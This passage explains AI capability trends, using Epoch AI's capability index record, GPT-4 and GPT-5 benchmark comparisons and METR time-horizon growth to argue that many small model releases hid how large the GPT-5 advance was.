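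Small steps add up. In Epoch AI's September data, the ECI record rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5, in 17 steps. The median step was only two points, less than the uncertainty in most of the scores. The two largest steps, to o1-mini and then to o1, added a total of 12.7 points. The other 15 added 23.6, about two-thirds of the total rise. Dismissing every step of less than five points as minor would therefore miss most of the progress.

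Many people thought GPT-5 was a smaller advance than GPT-4 had been, but this is hard to check because few benchmarks can compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Most of those on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were nearly saturated by the time GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI therefore compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 each with its predecessor, using tests that were prominent at the time and hard for the predecessor. Both made dramatic gains, but choosing tests this way makes large gains likely.

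METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, reaching 2.3 hours. The individual figures are uncertain enough that the two gains could be equal. The second gain also took five months less, so the horizon doubled about every six months in both periods.

What differed was how the gain reached users. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, o1-preview, o1 and o3, among others. The successive gains in time horizon were

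1.6 × 2.6 × 1.8 × 2.3 × 1.5 ≈ 26,

which matches the 25-fold total apart from rounding. People who already used o3 saw only the last factor, 1.5, when GPT-5 came out. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, GPT-5 would have looked like a far bigger breakthrough. By AI Impacts' formula, however, its jump would still have been close to zero. A 25-fold gain was about what 29 months of progress at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have produced.
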